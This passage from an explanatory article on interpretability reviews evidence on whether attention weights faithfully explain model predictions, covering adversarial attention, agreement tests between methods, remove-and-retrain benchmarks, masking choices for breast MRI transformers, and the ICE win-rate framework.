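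They also built a diagnostic model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours and then averages the words with weights it is given. If the weights from a recurrent network help this model, they must point to words that are informative by themselves. Finally, they trained adversaries, which are complete models that imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. An adversary has one set of parameters for all inputs, so it can't choose weights freely for each text. The table gives F1 scores:

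| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic model, weights from recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
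| Diagnostic model, weights from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic model performed better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It usually performed much worse with the adversary's weights, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. The adversary's weights worked well on the anemia dataset, partly because they stayed closer to the recurrent network's weights there.

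The IMDB adversary still classified very well, with an F1 of 0.905. Its attention weights diverged from the original model's by an average of 0.615, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.693. It could apparently predict well while attending to unhelpful words because a recurrent network's vector for each word also carries information from other positions. The diabetes result is less informative because that adversary's F1 had fallen to 0.690.

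These results show that learned attention isn't arbitrary, but they don't show that it is faithful, because the diagnostic model tests whether the weights find words that are useful for the *task*. Labels known by construction test much the same thing. The adversaries don't prove that attention is unfaithful either, because each adversary is a different network, and its attention may describe its own workings as well or as badly as the original attention describes the original network. They do show that a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee an informative heat map.

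Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible or a faithful one, and that researchers looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should be cautious. Adversaries, which are models trained to make the same predictions with different attention, may also be harder to train on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and natural language inference.

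*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares only the part of the attention that can affect the output, which it calls efficient attention. When alternative weights lead to nearly the same prediction, their efficient attention is also nearly the same. This fits the review example, where the alternative weights on "plot" and "thin" look completely different but give the final layer the same score. The finding is of little help to someone reading the heat map, because it shows the raw weights.

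### Should explanation methods agree with one another?

Jain and Wallace's first test led other researchers to treat a higher correlation with established methods as evidence that an explanation is better. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that researchers should stop doing this for attention. Agreement with another method is only useful evidence if that method is right, and no method has been shown to be reliable enough to serve as a standard. If the established methods don't agree with one another, low agreement with them doesn't count against attention in particular.

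The comparison used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 500 inputs from each of five datasets and three training runs. Kendall's τ between attention rollout and five other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. Most of the other methods agreed just as poorly with one another. The only higher values, from 0.39 to 0.60, were between methods built in related ways, such as integrated gradients and a version of SHAP based on it.

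We can take the argument further by applying the agreement test to LIME, one of the established methods. The table averages Neely and colleagues' values of τ with the four other non-attention methods, all of which use gradients:

| Dataset | Attention rollout | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| MNLI | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Quora | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| SNLI | 0.18 | 0.10 |

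LIME does worse than attention rollout on four of the five datasets. Anyone who rejects attention because it agrees poorly with gradient methods would have to reject LIME too.

Another weakness of Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace acknowledge, is that it counts pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose a review has 179 words, ten of which matter, and two methods rank these ten first in the same order. If they order the other 169 words at random, the expected τ is only 0.11, because 89% of pairs contain two words that don't matter. A τ of 0.20 could therefore mean excellent agreement about the top of the list or mediocre agreement throughout.

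Jain and Wallace reply that gradients and leaving out a word correlate much better with each other than with attention, although the same noise affects all three. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because both methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. They may therefore agree even on the order of words with tiny effects, and we would not expect attention to match that order.

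The objection to agreement tests has a limit, because the change in output after leaving out a word is a fact about the model as well as a way of explaining it. We can test a claim that attention predicts this change by comparing the two, without assuming that the change is the one true measure of importance. Abnar and Zuidema's correlation of 0.71 between rollout and the effect of replacing words is therefore still good evidence for a claim about replacing single words. Comparing attention with LIME doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because neither one measures the other.

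Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This can help in choosing a display for content moderators, for example, but it measures plausibility, so it cannot replace a test of the model.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deleting a word can lower the model's confidence simply by making the sentence ungrammatical. Removing "superb" from the review leaves "the acting is but plot feels thin and slow", a kind of sentence that may not have appeared in the training data. A drop in the curve could therefore reflect the word's importance, the broken sentence, or both.

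One answer is to retrain the model on the damaged inputs so that they become familiar. The ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark removes the highest-scoring elements from all the training and test inputs, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, note that several explanation methods performed close to random rankings on this benchmark.

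Redundancy can make a correct explanation fail the ROAR test. Suppose a model relies on "slow", and attention correctly ranks that word first. After we remove "slow" from every review, the retrained model can learn to use "thin" instead and lose no accuracy. *Recursive ROAR* addresses this by removing words in small steps and recomputing the scores from the retrained model after each one. The second model's attention should rank "thin" first, so the next step removes that word too. If the scores are good, accuracy eventually falls faster than when we remove words at random.

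Retraining at every step takes a lot of computing. With ten steps and five seeds per step, a single explanation method needs 50 training runs on one dataset, and the random baseline needs 50 more. A more fundamental problem is that every step tests a new model. The result describes how well a method works for a kind of model on a dataset, so it doesn't show whether the heat maps of a hospital's existing model are faithful. The pattern of removed words can also reveal the label. If the words with the most attention tend to be near the end of negative reviews and near the start of positive ones, the new model can predict the label from the position of the gaps, and accuracy stays high even though the important words are gone.

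F-Fidelity, an alternative that needs less compute, fine-tunes the model to handle damaged inputs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this tests whether an explanation would be faithful to a model that could handle such inputs, while an auditor wants to know whether it is faithful to the model in use.

### Removing patches from breast MRI scans

With images, the tester must also choose what to put in place of a removed patch. Poolpol and colleagues compared four treatments on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in steps of 5%. Black masking and white masking filled the patches with values far outside the range of the test images. The third treatment used the lowest intensity in the image, and the fourth, *attention masking*, kept the transformer from attending to the patches.

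The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's area is almost the same under black masking and attention masking (0.347 and 0.336), but the random order's area changes, probably because patches with extreme values disrupt the model wherever they are. As a result, Grad-CAM looks useless compared with the random order under black masking but good under attention masking. Reporting the random order next to each method shows that the choice of masking matters, which Grad-CAM's areas alone would hide.

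Poolpol and colleagues chose attention masking for their main comparison because it removes a patch without inserting anything artificial. There, attention did clearly better than random but worse than the best gradient-based maps. Unlike Grad-CAM's maps, however, attention maps are not specific to a class. To make the comparison fairer, they also averaged the gradient-based maps over the classes, using absolute gradients:

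| Order of removal or insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM, specific to a class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Rollout with gradients, specific to a class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Rollout with gradients, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |

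Attention's disadvantage largely disappears in the averaged comparison. Among the averaged maps, the best deletion area was 0.403 and the best insertion area was 0.568, both within 0.01 of last-layer attention. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of gradient-based maps comes from using class information rather than from finding important patches better. This is plausible, although averaging may also have damaged the maps in other ways. Averaged Grad-CAM is not far from random, and Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that their averaging is the best possible.

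The result doesn't make attention a better explanation of a particular diagnosis. A radiologist who wants to know why the model predicted a malignant lesion can use the class-specific map, which did better. The test set had only 116 scans, and the model classified 57% of them correctly, so the ranking of the methods may differ for other models.

### ICE and the comparison with random selections

The ICE framework makes the random baseline part of the score. Basu and Chakraborty keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

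(s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(whole input) − s(empty input)),

where s is the model's score for the prediction. They give the example of the sentence "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with a score of 0.78. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone get 0.72 and an empty input gets 0.50, the two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79% of the signal. They repeat the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of these that the explanation beats, so 50% is roughly chance level. It is slightly lower for very short texts, where a random selection is sometimes identical to the explanation and a tie doesn't count as a win.

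A high raw score can be misleading without a comparison against random removal. In a separate experiment on the reasoning steps of large language models, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness. The two measures led to different verdicts in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For one Llama model on SST, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%. Removing almost any steps damaged the output, and removing random steps usually damaged it more than removing the selected ones.

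In the main experiments, they tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets. They either deleted the unselected tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts, which keeps the length of the input but not its grammar. For attention, averaged over all layers and heads, the win rate could depend heavily on this choice:

| Model and dataset | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
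|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB (long reviews) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row would support opposite conclusions about the same attention weights. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching from deletion to replacement moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible because neither deletion nor replacement produces natural text. Even when the two results agree, they may not generalise, because both methods could share a bias.

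Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on SST-2, it ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts that asked for the same classification.

With deletion, explanations had a win rate below 50% in 18 of the 56 English settings. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", but only 4 of them involve attention, and the other 14 involve gradients. Attention's four win rates range from 44.0% to 49.4%. If random selections were the only source of variation, a win rate averaged over 500 texts would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so 49.4% is indistinguishable from chance, while 44.0% is probably below it. Some gradient results are much clearer failures, such as the 29.5% win rate for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where random tokens usually preserved the prediction better than the selected ones.

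### What this means for AUROC against human rationales

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that match human highlights are more faithful. For about 400 e-SNLI inputs per model, they measured the correlation between the win rate and the overlap (intersection over union) of the selected and highlighted tokens. In all three models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. A sample of this size would probably miss a correlation weaker than 0.14, so a weak relationship is possible, but a strong one is very unlikely in these models.

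This comparison between inputs shows that we have no reason to trust attention more as an account of the model's behaviour on sentence pairs where it matches the highlights unusually well. It doesn't directly show whether methods with a higher average AUROC are more faithful. Ferreira and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to testing that, because it more than doubled attention's AUROC against rationales without any sign that the model relied more on the highlighted words. A high AUROC against human rationales therefore doesn't establish that the model used those words, and a low one doesn't show that the attention is unfaithful.

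AUROC can still be useful in a test of faithfulness if the labels come from the model's behaviour. Deleting single words from the review changes the confidence in "negative" by −0.40 for "slow", −0.23 for "thin", +0.12 for "superb" and less than 0.05 for every other word. If we call a word important when deleting it changes the confidence by at least 0.10 in either direction, the important words are the three the annotator marked, and the AUROC is again 0.905. If we count only words whose deletion *lowers* the confidence by at least 0.10, "superb" becomes unimportant and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Both results now compare attention with the model's behaviour, but deletion can create unnatural inputs and understate the importance of redundant words.
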